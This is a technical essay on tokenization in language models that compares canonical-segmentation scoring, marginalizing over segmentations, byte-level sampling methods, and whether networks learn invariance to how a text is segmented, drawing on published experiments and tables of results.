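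| Task and measure | Llama, standard | Llama, canonical | Qwen, standard | Qwen, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, quality score | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spell checking, similarity to the original | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing, similarity of meaning | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics, accuracy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Generation slowed slightly, from 0.018–0.020 to 0.018–0.023 seconds per token. Chatzi and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, and most of the score differences are within the margins of error. But canonical generation scored lower in 25 of the 34 comparisons across all languages in the translation, spell-checking and rephrasing tests, and higher in only one. The largest drop was in Portuguese spell checking with Llama, from 0.81 to 0.72.

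If non-canonical probability were only waste, removing it shouldn't make the output worse. The likely explanation for the worse output is warping, and Chatzi and colleagues suggest something similar. Suppose a model has written the token " wor" while writing "world". If the tokenizer never puts "ld" after " wor", masking forbids that ending, and the model has to write some other word. Rejection sampling, which conditions exactly, would discard the attempt and start again. Comparing the output with that of exact conditioning would therefore be a fairer test of the view, but Chatzi and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

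The mask matters less when a model always takes the most probable token. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to choose from a fixed list of up to 5,000 values. The model produced the same token sequence whether the mask allowed every segmentation or only the canonical one, in all 100 samples at each of four list sizes.

### Joining two texts

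The rule "encode, then run the network" has a problem with text that arrives in parts. GPT-2's split of "Thing" into [T, hing] is an example. The encoder turns "Th" into [Th] and "ing" into [ing], so each part is canonical, but the joined sequence [Th, ing] is not:

$$\mathrm{enc}(\text{Th}) + \mathrm{enc}(\text{ing}) \neq \mathrm{enc}(\text{Thing}).$$

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* that joining two canonical BPE sequences gives a canonical one exactly when no merge crosses the boundary as the encoder processes the combined text. In "Thing", the encoder attaches the "h" to the letters after it before it gets to the merge T + h.

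A user's prompt and the model's reply are joined in the same way, because the end of the prompt forces a token boundary. Hayase and colleagues gave OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the prompt "Hello wor". The model assigned "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 as the next token. After "Hello" alone, it assigned " world" a probability of 0.03. The partial word made the expected text less likely, as the trailing space did in the proverb about the blind.

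Xu and colleagues found a larger gap with Llama 3.2 1B. The canonical sequence for " natural language processing" has probability $4.77 \times 10^{-8}$. If we instead encode the text up to "processin" and then add "g", the resulting sequence has probability $1.58 \times 10^{-15}$, about 30 million times lower.

Few people stop typing in the middle of an English word, but in other kinds of text a prompt can naturally end inside a token. Chinese has no spaces between words, and in the tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined, 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. They asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, cut off at such a boundary. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 15% of the time, compared with 94% when they moved the end of the prompt back to the nearest token boundary. In code, the figures were 5% and 88%. Larger models did no better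 than small ones, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly. Chat applications mostly avoid the problem by placing special tokens between the prompt and the reply.

One repair still uses only canonical sequences. We consider all canonical sequences whose text begins with "Hello wor", including those in which " world" is a single token, and compute the share of their probability that belongs to sequences beginning with "Hello world". This replaces encoding the prompt and predicting what comes next. Hayase and colleagues' program, ByteSampler, lists the canonical sequences that cover the prompt, allowing only the last token to extend past the prompt's end. It then picks one according to its probability and continues from there. In the repetition test, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 100% in Chinese, German and code,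 and needed about one extra run of the network per prompt.

A defender of the view can deal with prompts that end inside a token, but has to give up the simple formula of running the network once on enc(prompt) to get the probability of a continuation. The probability must instead come from the model's distribution over whole canonical sequences, which may divide the prompt's last few characters differently from enc(prompt).

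### Non-canonical input

ByteSampler keeps non-canonical sequences away from the network, but in ordinary use models sometimes write them, and each later token then depends on them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper on a system for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, gives the example of a model that writes "having" as [h, aving]. The surrounding software passes the text on, and when "having" appears in a later prompt, the encoder splits it as [hav, ing].

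The training system now has two token sequences for the same text. If it puts the original tokens back into the later prompt, the network reads a non-canonical sequence, and the system evaluates the model's next response under a different prompt from the one that produced it. If it uses the new encoding, the prompt is canonical but doesn't match the tokens the model wrote. Re-encoding fits the view better, since f depends only on the string. But in the middle of a reply, a model normally continues from its own tokens without re-encoding them.

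The view doesn't determine what the network should output after [h, aving]. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) proves that, under the true distribution, a non-canonical sequence has probability zero and the distribution of the next token after it is undefined, because a conditional probability is a ratio and here both parts are zero. The argument that non-canonical output is an error relied on the true distribution giving that output probability zero. For non-canonical input there is no true value to compare with, so the toy model's 0.6 at [a, b] can't be an error in the same sense.

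*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) sets the probability of all non-canonical sequences to zero, and notes that this does not worsen perplexity, a standard score based on the average loss. But perplexity on canonical text, like the training loss, does not measure how the network behaves on non-canonical prefixes. If only the canonical segmentation counts, two networks that differ only on those prefixes compute the same function over strings.

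## The view that a string's probability is the sum over its segmentations

Suppose we run the toy model a thousand times and keep only the text. About 600 runs produce [ab] and about 100 produce [a, b], but both decode to "ab", so we can't tell them apart. The text "ab" turns up about 700 times, "ba" about 250 and "a" about 50. On this view, those frequencies are the model's probabilities for strings, so "ab" has probability 0.70. The canonical rule gives it 0.60, or 0.667 after conditioning.

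In general, a sampled token sequence t produces the string s exactly when dec(t) = s. A single run yields only one sequence, so the probabilities of the different segmentations add up:

$$P(s) = \sum_{t\,:\,\mathrm{dec}(t) = s} p(t).$$

This is the *marginal probability* of s. In their 2024 paper on characters, Vieira and colleagues define a tokenized language model's distribution over strings this way and note that the encoder doesn't appear in the formula. The encoder prepares the training data, but once training is done, the network and the decoder determine which texts the model produces.

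The sum has finitely many terms if every token decodes to at least one character, because a string of n characters has no segmentation longer than n tokens. Gastaldi and colleagues note that tokens that decode to the empty string would break this guarantee, since a sequence could contain any number of them.

The probabilities P assigns to strings add up to 1 without correction, because each token sequence decodes to exactly one string. P can also rank strings differently from the canonical score, whereas conditioning on canonicality never changes the ranking. In the toy model, both scores rank "ab" above "ba", but "ab" is 2.4 times as probable as "ba" by the canonical score and 2.8 times as probable by the sum.

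### The consistency theorem

The theorem of Gastaldi and colleagues concerns a model trained on more and more data. Let p* be the true distribution over strings and q* the distribution over token sequences that the encoder produces from it. Training gives a series of estimates q₁, q₂, …, which is *consistent* if $q_n(t)$ approaches $q^*(t)$ for every token sequence t. Decoding each $q_n$ gives a distribution over strings, $P_n$. If the series $q_n$ is consistent, then $P_n$ is consistent for p* exactly when encoding and then decoding leaves p* unchanged, which is the same condition the tokenizer must meet for a perfect network.

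Most of the proof shows that decoding preserves convergence. This isn't obvious because, with a general decoder, a string could have infinitely many segmentations, and infinitely many small errors might add up to a large one. Gastaldi and colleagues rule this out by proving that when probability distributions on a countable set converge at every point, the sum of their errors also goes to zero. So $P_n$ converges to the distribution we get by encoding and decoding real text, which for ordinary BPE is p* itself.

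The theorem supports the sum but doesn't favor it over the canonical score. For an ordinary BPE tokenizer, $q_n(\mathrm{enc}(s))$ approaches $q^*(\mathrm{enc}(s))$, which equals $p^*(s)$. Both scores are therefore right in the limit, and they differ only when training is imperfect, as it is for every real model.

Such a model spreads a text's probability over several segmentations, although the encoder produces only one. Gastaldi and colleagues call this *spurious ambiguity* because it comes from the estimate and is absent from the true distribution. They contrast it with ambiguity that developers introduce on purpose, by training on random segmentations, and with ambiguity in the language itself. Without spaces, for example, "anicecream" could mean "an ice cream" or "a nice cream", and a tokenizer could in principle reflect both readings. They prescribe summing over the segmentations for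 all three kinds.

In the toy model, this "spurious" probability belongs to the text "ab", which people who use the model will see 70% of the time. The canonical view discards it. Because the sum contains the canonical term, the loss under the sum, $-\log_2 P(s)$, is at most the canonical loss for any text. For "ab", the loss is 0.515 bits under the sum and 0.737 bits under the canonical view.

### Questions about a text

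The view is less natural for text that the model reads. The toy model answers yes with probability 0.9 after [ab] and 0.6 after [a, b]. If the model wrote "ab" itself and we see only the text, the probability that it used [ab] is 0.60/0.70 = 6/7. Weighting the two answers accordingly gives

$$\tfrac{6}{7} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.6 \approx 0.857,$$

compared with 0.9 on the canonical input. (This assumes that the question itself is equally probable after either segmentation. If it weren't, its probability would change the weights.)

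When a model generates text, the frequencies of strings follow the summation rule automatically, but someone has to choose to apply the rule to text the model reads. The weights 6/7 and 1/7 apply to text the model produced, whereas the text in a prompt usually comes from a person, and the encoder always turns it into [ab]. Someone who asks the question a thousand times therefore gets about 900 yeses, and would have to randomize the segmentation themselves to get about 857. A defender can reply that 0.857 is the probability of yes under the model's own distribution over whole documents, which include the text, question and answer. This reply is coherent, but it defines "the model's answer" as a number that ordinary use never produces.

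### Why the exact sum is hard to compute

A string's segmentations are easy to count, and summing their probabilities would also be easy if each token's probability depended only on the token before it. In a language model, it depends on all the tokens before it. Two segmentations that reach the same position in the string can therefore give the same next token different probabilities, so we can't combine their probabilities at that point.

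Geh and colleagues prove that computing a string's marginal probability is #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists.

Their proof turns formulas into strings. For example, the formula "x or y" becomes the string "abcabcd", with a vocabulary of a, ab, bc, c and d. The first "abc" represents x and the second y. Each can be cut as [a, bc], meaning true, or [ab, c], meaning false, so the string has four segmentations, one for each assignment of truth values. A model could give each way of cutting the two "abc"s a probability of 0.164, then give the final d a probability near 1 if the cuts make the formula true and near 0 if they don't. The string's marginal probability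 would then be about 3 × 0.164, and dividing by 0.164 gives the number of assignments that make the formula true, which is three. A longer formula needs one "abc" for each variable and one d for each clause.

The proof assumes that a language model can represent any next-token distributions, including contrived ones such as these. The result is for the worst case, and doesn't show that the sum is hard to approximate for GPT-2 on an English sentence. The practical obstacle there is that the network has to score each segmentation, and there are many of them.

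### How sampling can miss most of the sum

The usual way around this is *importance sampling*. We draw segmentations from some other distribution r(t | s), called the proposal, which is easy to sample from. For each draw we compute p(t)/r(t | s), and then we average:

$$P(s) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(t_k)}{r(t_k \mid s)}.$$

Dividing by r corrects for how often the proposal produces each segmentation. The average equals the string's probability in expectation, as long as r gives positive probability to every segmentation that has positive probability under p.

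With few draws, the estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose that for the string "ab" the proposal picks [ab] with probability 0.1 and [a, b] with probability 0.9. A draw of [ab] contributes 0.60/0.1 = 6, and a draw of [a, b] contributes 0.10/0.9 = 0.111. The expected value is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70, which is the correct sum. But five draws include no [ab] 59% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.111, which is lower than the canonical term alone. If exactly one of the five draws is [ab], the estimate is 1.29, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1.

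The ideal proposal picks each segmentation with probability equal to its share of the text's probability. For "ab" the shares are 6/7 and 1/7, so every draw contributes exactly 0.70 and one draw is enough. But calculating those shares requires the sum we are trying to find.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem while testing their method in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* The method divides a text into blocks. When they set the maximum block length too low, some canonical tokens didn't fit in a block, so the method could never sample the canonical segmentation. For French text, the estimated sum was then lower on average than the canonical probability, which is impossible for the true sum. Raising the limit from 17 characters to 21 fixed this. Geh and colleagues likewise found that the estimates furthest from the canonical probability came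 from samples that didn't include the canonical segmentation.

### How much the sum adds

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued for evaluating models with the sum. They regard a tokenizer as a weak language model, since its designers fit it to text statistics. The canonical score therefore reflects the quality of both the network and the tokenizer. A bad split of an unfamiliar word lowers the network's score, whereas the sum also includes the better splits.

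They trained English and German models on news text with a Unigram tokenizer, which assigns probabilities to segmentations and can therefore serve as the proposal distribution for sampling. They scored each document with 128 segmentations. In one method, they drew these at random. In another, they took the 128 that the tokenizer rated highest and added up the network's probabilities for them, which can only underestimate the full sum. The table gives *perplexity* per word, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from their figures.

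| Test text | Canonical | 128 random draws | 128 highest-rated | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 22.62 | 22.73 | 22.56 | 0.09% |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 61.09 | 59.71 | 0.21% |
| English science abstracts | 179.20 | 176.38 | 175.98 | 0.35% |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 206.89 | 192.21 | 0.18% |

The estimates from random draws were worse than the canonical score on three of these four texts. The true sum can't be worse, so those estimates were poor. The results also depended on cutting a repeated word the same way throughout a document. When Cao and Rimell let the cuts vary, the random estimate for German web pages rose to 219.63. On English news, a repeated word had an average loss of 2.59 if it had appeared before in the same segmentation, and 16.69 if it had appeared only in other segmentations.

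About five of the 128 segmentations contributed nearly all of the sum on the science abstracts, and using only the best one recovered most of the gain. So the improvement came mainly from finding a segmentation to which the network assigned a higher probability than the canonical one.

Chirkova and colleagues wanted a method for models without a Unigram tokenizer, and used the language model itself as the proposal. Their program takes blocks that roughly correspond to words, lists up to 128 segmentations of each block, and has the model score them in the context of the segmentations already chosen. It picks one in proportion to its score and moves on to the next block. They drew 30 segmentations for each 800-token text, using GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022. Some of their results:

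| Model and text | Reduction in loss | Blocks with a non-canonical draw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.30% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.56% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2, White House speeches | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.10% | 0.2% |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 1.00% | 1.8% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.31% | 3.5% |

They summarize this as a gap of no more than 0.5% in most cases. "Most" is a bit generous, since the gap is below 0.5% for only 8 of their 16 combinations of model and text, but it never reaches 2%. Long, complex words account for much of the gap. GPT-2 picked the canonical segmentation with probability above 0.999 for 90% of the blocks in Wikipedia text. The probability was below one half for only 0.7% of blocks, among them "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". Common words are one or two tokens long and appear often in the training data, while a rare word needs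 several tokens in a combination that hardly appears there.

The two papers use different units, which makes their results seem further apart than they are. Cao and Rimell's largest improvement is 1.9% in perplexity, but less than 0.4% of the loss, which Chirkova and colleagues report. By that measure, Cao and Rimell, who argue for the sum, find if anything a smaller effect than Chirkova and colleagues, who doubt that the sum matters.

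Such gaps can be ignored when comparing two models by average loss, but they matter when calculating the probability of a particular text. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap is 0.005 bits per character, which adds up to 15 bits over 3,000 characters. A text of that length is then about 33,000 times as probable as its canonical segmentation.

String length also helps to explain why Geh and colleagues found the canonical term dominant. They tested single words and short strings from a question-answering test, where other segmentations can add little probability, and the estimated sum was not meaningfully above the canonical probability in any of those cases. They did find exceptions among rare words. Gemma, an open model from Google, gives [tongue, less] 52% of the probability of "tongueless", although its tokenizer splits the word differently. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical [Hyp, nop, atu,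 rist] has 0.04% of the probability and [Hyp, no, patu, rist] has 99.5%.

People sometimes cite the canonicality rate Z as evidence in this dispute, but it measures something slightly different. Z is the average canonical share over the texts that the model itself writes:

$$Z = \sum_s P(s) \cdot \frac{p(\mathrm{enc}(s))}{P(s)}.$$

In the toy model, the share is 6/7 for "ab" and 1 for the other two strings, which averages to 0.90. A model can have a low Z because it generates long or strange texts, yet still put nearly all of an ordinary English sentence's probability on the canonical segmentation.

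### Accuracy gains from combining segmentations

Having found that the sum barely differed from the canonical score, Geh and colleagues tested whether other segmentations were useful anyway. In multiple-choice tests, a model usually picks the answer whose canonical segmentation has the highest probability after the question. They replaced that probability with a sampled estimate of the sum over segmentations of the answer, and left the question canonical. They chose the number of samples, between 1 and 256, on separate questions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after, with the number of samples in brackets:

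| Test | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2B | Mamba 130M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 59.6 → 60.4 (41) | 54.7 → 55.8 (256) | 32.4 → 31.6 (256) |
| SocialIQA | 44.1 → 45.4 (238) | 48.7 → 48.9 (140) | 39.1 → 40.9 (256) |
| OpenBookQA | 30.8 → 33.1 (7) | 30.2 → 31.0 (163) | 16.6 → 22.3 (1) |

Accuracy rose in eight of nine cases, but this is odd evidence for the sum. With enough samples, the estimate should approach the true sum, which they found to be close to the canonical score, so any advantage over that score should shrink. They observed the gains before the estimates had converged. The largest gain used a single random segmentation for each answer, which is a very poor estimate. That gain took Mamba from 16.6% to 22.3% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%. Adding noise would also raise the accuracy of a model that does worse than chance.

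A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Geh and colleagues scored the answers once by their canonical segmentations and once by all the others, then mixed the two scores with an adjustable weight. On a separate set of questions, the best weight for the canonical score ranged from 0 to 0.64, far below the canonical segmentation's share of the true sum. Accuracy again rose in eight of nine cases, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. Each test used at most 1,000 questions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one question.

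If the larger gains hold up, the network's scores for unfamiliar segmentations contain some information about which answer is right. But extracting it required weighting those segmentations much more heavily than the model does. Geh and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the mixture rather than the sum.

### Turning a token model into a character model

The sum over a whole text's segmentations gives only the probability of that complete text. To generate text or continue a prompt, we also need the probability of the next character, and therefore the probability that a text begins with a given string. Vieira and colleagues compute this from a *covering*, the set of token sequences whose last token reaches the end of the string and may extend past it.

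In the toy model, the covering of "a" consists of [ab], which extends one letter past "a", and [a]. Sequences begin with these tokens with probabilities 0.60 and 0.15, so a text starts with "a" with probability 0.75. The covering of "ab" consists of [ab] and [a, b], with a total probability of 0.70. The probability of b after "a" is therefore 0.70/0.75 = 0.933. If we encoded the prompt "a" as [a] and ran the network, b would have a probability of only 2/3, because that encoding rules out the token ab.

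The algorithm reads the string one character at a time and keeps a list of candidate sequences with their probabilities. When a new character arrives, it does one of two things with each candidate:

- If the candidate's last token already extends past the current position, the algorithm keeps it only if the token's next character matches.
- If the candidate ends exactly at the current position, the algorithm replaces it with one longer candidate for every vocabulary token that begins with the new character.

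The probabilities on the list add up to the probability that a text begins with the string. To predict the next character, the algorithm extends the list by one step and adds up the probabilities for each possible character.

Without pruning, the list grows exponentially. For GPT-2 and the unfinished greeting "Hello, worl" it has 36,608 entries, but one entry, which ends in the token " world", has 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the K most probable groups of candidates, where the members of a group differ only in an unfinished last token. On Llama 3.2 1B, the error in the next-byte distribution, measured against K = 128, was small at K = 2 and hardly fell beyond K = 8. At K = 8 the program processed about 65 bytes per second. They expect the method to need a much larger K for models trained on random segmentations, because these models' probability is less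 concentrated.

Other methods are faster because they keep only canonical candidates. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* presents one such method, and Hayase and colleagues present another, ByteSampler. For random 100-character excerpts, Hayase and colleagues calculate that the full covering would require the network to process about $2 \times 10^{30}$ tokens on average. The earlier canonical method needs 73, or 26 if it reuses stored results, and ByteSampler needs 24.2, compared with 23.5 for encoding the excerpt alone. ByteSampler needs so few because BPE's next token never depends on text more than a fixed distance ahead. All canonical candidates therefore agree except near the end of the prompt, and the list stays short however long the text is.

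Both papers call their methods exact only up to the probability of non-canonical sequences. The methods still sum over the canonical candidates, so they combine the canonical view with the summation view.

Comparing the two kinds of method also tests how much non-canonical segmentations add. Vieira and colleagues reported large gains. On the first 4,000 bytes of a WikiText test set, summing reduced the loss of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.76 bits per byte to 0.64, or about 16%, and three other models improved by 17% to 19%. They attribute this to probability on non-canonical segmentations. But Hayase and colleagues ran both the summing method and ByteSampler, which ignores non-canonical segmentations, on 10,000 short excerpts with a Llama 3 model of the same size. Both had a loss of 0.986 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with K = 128 for the summing method. The margin of error was 0.003,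 so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a percent, but not one of 16%.

The comparison is imperfect because the excerpts came from different sources, but Chirkova and colleagues also used WikiText and found a gap of only 0.45% for GPT-2. Most of the larger gain probably has another cause, perhaps a difference in how the baseline was calculated.

Comparing or combining models with different vocabularies requires some function over strings, and a distribution over bytes provides one, whichever version we use. Two such models have no token sequences in common, but both assign probabilities to the next byte. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte predictions of three small models from different developers, and the combination beat the best single model on five of seven tests.

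That function also depends on how we sample. We derived the sum by assuming that we draw tokens with the network's probabilities, but many applications sharpen those probabilities first or always take the most probable token. If we always take the most probable token, the toy model writes "ab" every time. Applying either rule to bytes can also produce different text from applying it to tokens. In a code-completion test, Hayase and colleagues sharpened the probabilities by the same factor at each level, and the model solved 81% of the problems with byte-level sharpening and 79% with token-level sharpening.

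### Different networks with the same sum

Summing over segmentations defines a function over strings for any network that assigns probabilities to token sequences, provided the decoder maps each sequence to one string. The marginal distribution is well defined whether the network treats [ab] and [a, b] identically or as unrelated inputs.

We can see this by changing the toy model's answers and leaving its probabilities for writing [ab] and [a, b] as they were:

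| Network | Yes after [ab] | Yes after [a, b] | Weighted answer for "ab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.857 |
| Segmentation-invariant | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Opposite answers | 1 | 0 | 0.857 |

All three compute the same function over strings by this rule, although the last one reverses its answer when the segmentation changes. In real models the weights are usually far more uneven than 6/7 and 1/7. If non-canonical segmentations have 0.1% of a text's probability, the network's outputs on them can change the weighted answer by at most 0.001. We have to compare a network's outputs on individual segmentations to find out whether it responds to the text itself.

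## The view that the model has learned a function of the text

The canonical view and the summation view both get a function over strings by adding a rule to the network. Such a rule may be unnecessary if the network has learned to give nearly the same output for every segmentation of a text. There would then be a function f on strings with F(t) ≈ f(dec(t)), and the network itself would compute it.

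A person who reads English can read "to-ken-s" without ever having seen the word broken up that way, because they know which letters the pieces contain. On this view, a capable model similarly learns to recognize text however it is segmented. Nothing in a network's construction ensures that it respects what its tokens stand for, as a defender of the token view pointed out, but networks learn to write grammatical English from data without any such guarantee.

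The comparison with grammar is imperfect because the training loss penalises bad grammar directly, while ordinary training texts almost never contain a non-canonical prefix. If invariance emerges, it must therefore come indirectly from training on canonical text.

### Why training might reward spelling

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, proposed a candidate. The tokenizer used by GPT models gives closely related strings very different tokens:

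| String | Canonical segmentation |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" after a space | [ dictionary] |
| "dictionary" without a space | [d, ictionary] |
| "dictionaries" after a space | [ diction, aries] |
| "dictionaries" without a space | [d, iction, aries] |
| "dicionary", a typo | [d, icion, ary] |

The first two rows have no token in common, but much the same text is likely to follow both, so a network predicts better if it treats them as the same word. Learning each correspondence separately would mean learning a lot of them. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word, with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 segmentations in one sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text. Learning how tokens are spelled would cover all of these at once and let the network interpret combinations it has never seen, such as [d, iction, ary], a non-canonical segmentation of "dictionary"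 that uses only tokens from the table.

A network that memorised 200 correspondences could have the same loss as one that learned spelling, so the loss doesn't determine how a network behaves on non-canonical input. The argument is that training is more likely to find the general solution.

Networks learn a good deal about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald trained small classifiers to tell from a token's vector alone whether the token contains a given letter. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 93.7, compared with 48.4 for random vectors. Grammar explains a little of this, since many adverbs contain a "y", but classifiers given only grammatical information scored at most 61.2.

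To test the proposed cause, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on text in which they re-segmented some words at random. The score rose from 63.2 to 66.0 with 5% of words re-segmented, but fell to 62.3 with 50%, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely. The effect is small, and they present it only as a proof of concept.

This mechanism may also teach the network something other than a function of the text. "Dicionary" and "dictionary" are different strings, but the mechanism pushes the network to treat them alike. The network could respond by becoming tolerant of odd input in general. It would then give similar outputs for [d, ictionary] and [d, iction, ary], but also for the typo, which would be a problem if someone asked it to proofread.

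### What counts as nearly the same

To make the claim precise, we need a distance d between outputs and a tolerance ε. The network is *approximately invariant* if

$$d(F(t), F(t')) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathrm{dec}(t) = \mathrm{dec}(t').$$

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* defines the error between two segmentations as a distance of this kind. The definition says very little until someone chooses d and ε. The toy model answers yes with probability 0.9 after [ab] and 0.6 after [a, b], and different distances give different verdicts on it:

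| Distance | Value for the toy model |
|---|---|
| Whether the most probable answer changes | 0 |
| Difference in the probability of yes | 0.30 |
| KL divergence of the second answer from the first | 0.33 bits |

The toy model is exactly invariant by the first measure, but by the second it is invariant only if we tolerate a difference of 0.3. With a tolerance of 1, every possible network would count as invariant. A tolerance that looks strict for one token can be loose for a long reply. If each token of a 500-token reply is 1% more probable under one segmentation of the prompt than under another, the whole reply is about 145 times as probable.

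We also have to decide whether the condition must hold for every segmentation or only on average. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) use both versions in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They measure average accuracy over randomly drawn segmentations, and they define a worst-case risk as the largest change in output among all segmentations within k edits of the original, averaged over texts. A network that reverses its answer on one segmentation in a hundred does well on the first measure and can do very badly on the second.

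If a network is invariant for every segmentation to within a small ε in probability, the choice between the canonical rule and the summation rule hardly matters for reading. The canonical rule gives F(enc(s)), and the summation rule gives a weighted average of values within ε of F(enc(s)), so the two answers differ by at most ε.

### Signs of emergence in an ordinary model

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked for invariance in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developers did not train it to be invariant. They gave programming problems to copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, both in canonical form and with about half of the tokens re-segmented. They then compared the model's internal vectors for the two forms at the last token of the prompt.

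In most layers, the average displacement from the canonical vector shrank during pretraining, though not to zero. In the final layer, it grew. That layer differs from the previous one only by a normalization step, which rescales the vector, so the growth may partly reflect the vectors' scale. Other researchers avoid this problem by scaling all vectors to the same length before comparing them. Even then, internal distances are indirect evidence, because later steps can amplify a small difference or remove a large one.

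Jain and colleagues also added typos to the prompts, and the average displacement again shrank in every layer they plotted except the last. This fits the suspicion that the network learns a general tolerance of odd input, including unusual segmentation.

The model also solved a growing share of problems from re-segmented prompts during pretraining, and that share jumped when the developers fine-tuned it on example answers. But its success on canonical prompts rose at the same time, so Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness to segmentation rises with general competence and isn't a separate skill.

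Whether these outputs count as "the same" again depends on the distance. Jain and colleagues compared programs by breaking each one into small pieces of its syntax tree and counting the pieces they share. If two programs have m and n pieces, and c pieces in common, their distance is

$$1 - \frac{2c}{m + n}.$$

Two programs with no pieces in common have a tree distance of 1. The correct programs that the model wrote from different segmentations of the same prompt often had quite different structures. Those programs count as the same output if we only check whether they pass their tests, but as different outputs if we measure tree distance. The paper describes the invariance overall as "substantial, but incomplete".

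### Training on several segmentations

Developers can also train for invariance directly, by varying the segmentation of the training text. Taku Kudo proposed this for translation systems in 2018, using a Unigram tokenizer. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) extended the method to ordinary BPE. At each step of encoding, the tokenizer ignores each available merge with probability p, then applies the highest-ranked merge that is left. If none is left, it stops.

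In the earlier example of "lower", suppose the tokenizer has made the first three merges and reached [low, e, r·]. The only merge available is e + r·. With p = 0.1, the tokenizer ignores it one time in ten and returns [low, e, r·], which is non-canonical. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary BPE, and setting it to 1 gives single characters. Provilkov and colleagues mostly used 0.1 in training and 0 afterwards, and translation scores rose by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale.

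*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure that works with any tokenizer. It starts from the canonical sequence, picks a token at random, and replaces it with a random pair of vocabulary tokens that spell the same string. By default, it makes one attempt for every ten tokens in the text. Later attempts can split the resulting tokens again.

They pretrained separate 50-million-parameter models with StochasTok, with BPE-dropout, and on canonical text only. They then fine-tuned each model on canonically encoded questions about letters, such as which of four words contains "ec". Only the StochasTok model reached nearly perfect accuracy. Another model, which learned addition with StochasTok, could also add numbers whose digits were grouped in ways that did not appear in training. The method also works after pretraining. For a small model already trained for 30,000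 steps on canonical text, 2,000 more steps with StochasTok were enough.

Sims and colleagues also gave the models six segmentations of "The chef sighed and put the". The StochasTok model continued five of them with "dish on the table". The canonically trained model's continuations included "knife in his mouth" and "au, and then he turned". These are selected examples from very small models, but they suggest that canonical training doesn't produce much invariance to segmentation at that size.

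DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with a narrower version of the same idea, in which some punctuation tokens were split at random. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that some tokens combine punctuation with a line break, so without the splitting, a prompt that ended in punctuation but no line break would end in a way that was rare in its training data.

Training on randomly chosen tokenizations changes what the network is supposed to compute. Canonical training defines no correct next-token distribution after a non-canonical prefix, so the toy model's 0.6 at [a, b] can't be an error. If the training data contain both [ab] and [a, b], the correct answer is the same after either one, so at least one of 0.9 and 0.6 is wrong. Invariance in a model trained this way is therefore not evidence that canonical training would produce it.

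The new requirement covers only the segmentations that the training procedure can generate. Steger and colleagues point out that StochasTok can't turn the token "revolution" into [re, vol, ution] if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it always splits one token into two. It is also more likely to produce some segmentations than others with the same number of splits. They propose alternatives, including Uniform-k, which samples uniformly from all segmentations at a given edit distance from the canonical one.

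### Gains and costs

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the letter questions and tested it on canonical questions and on questions with uniformly random segmentations. The splitting rate is the number of splits per canonical token in training:

| Fine-tuning | Splitting rate | Accuracy on canonical questions | Change on random segmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
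| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-k | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-k | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

At a rate of 0.5, the gap almost disappears without reducing canonical accuracy. However, the timing matters, because a small model trained with StochasTok only in pretraining and then fine-tuned on canonical text was only mildly robust.

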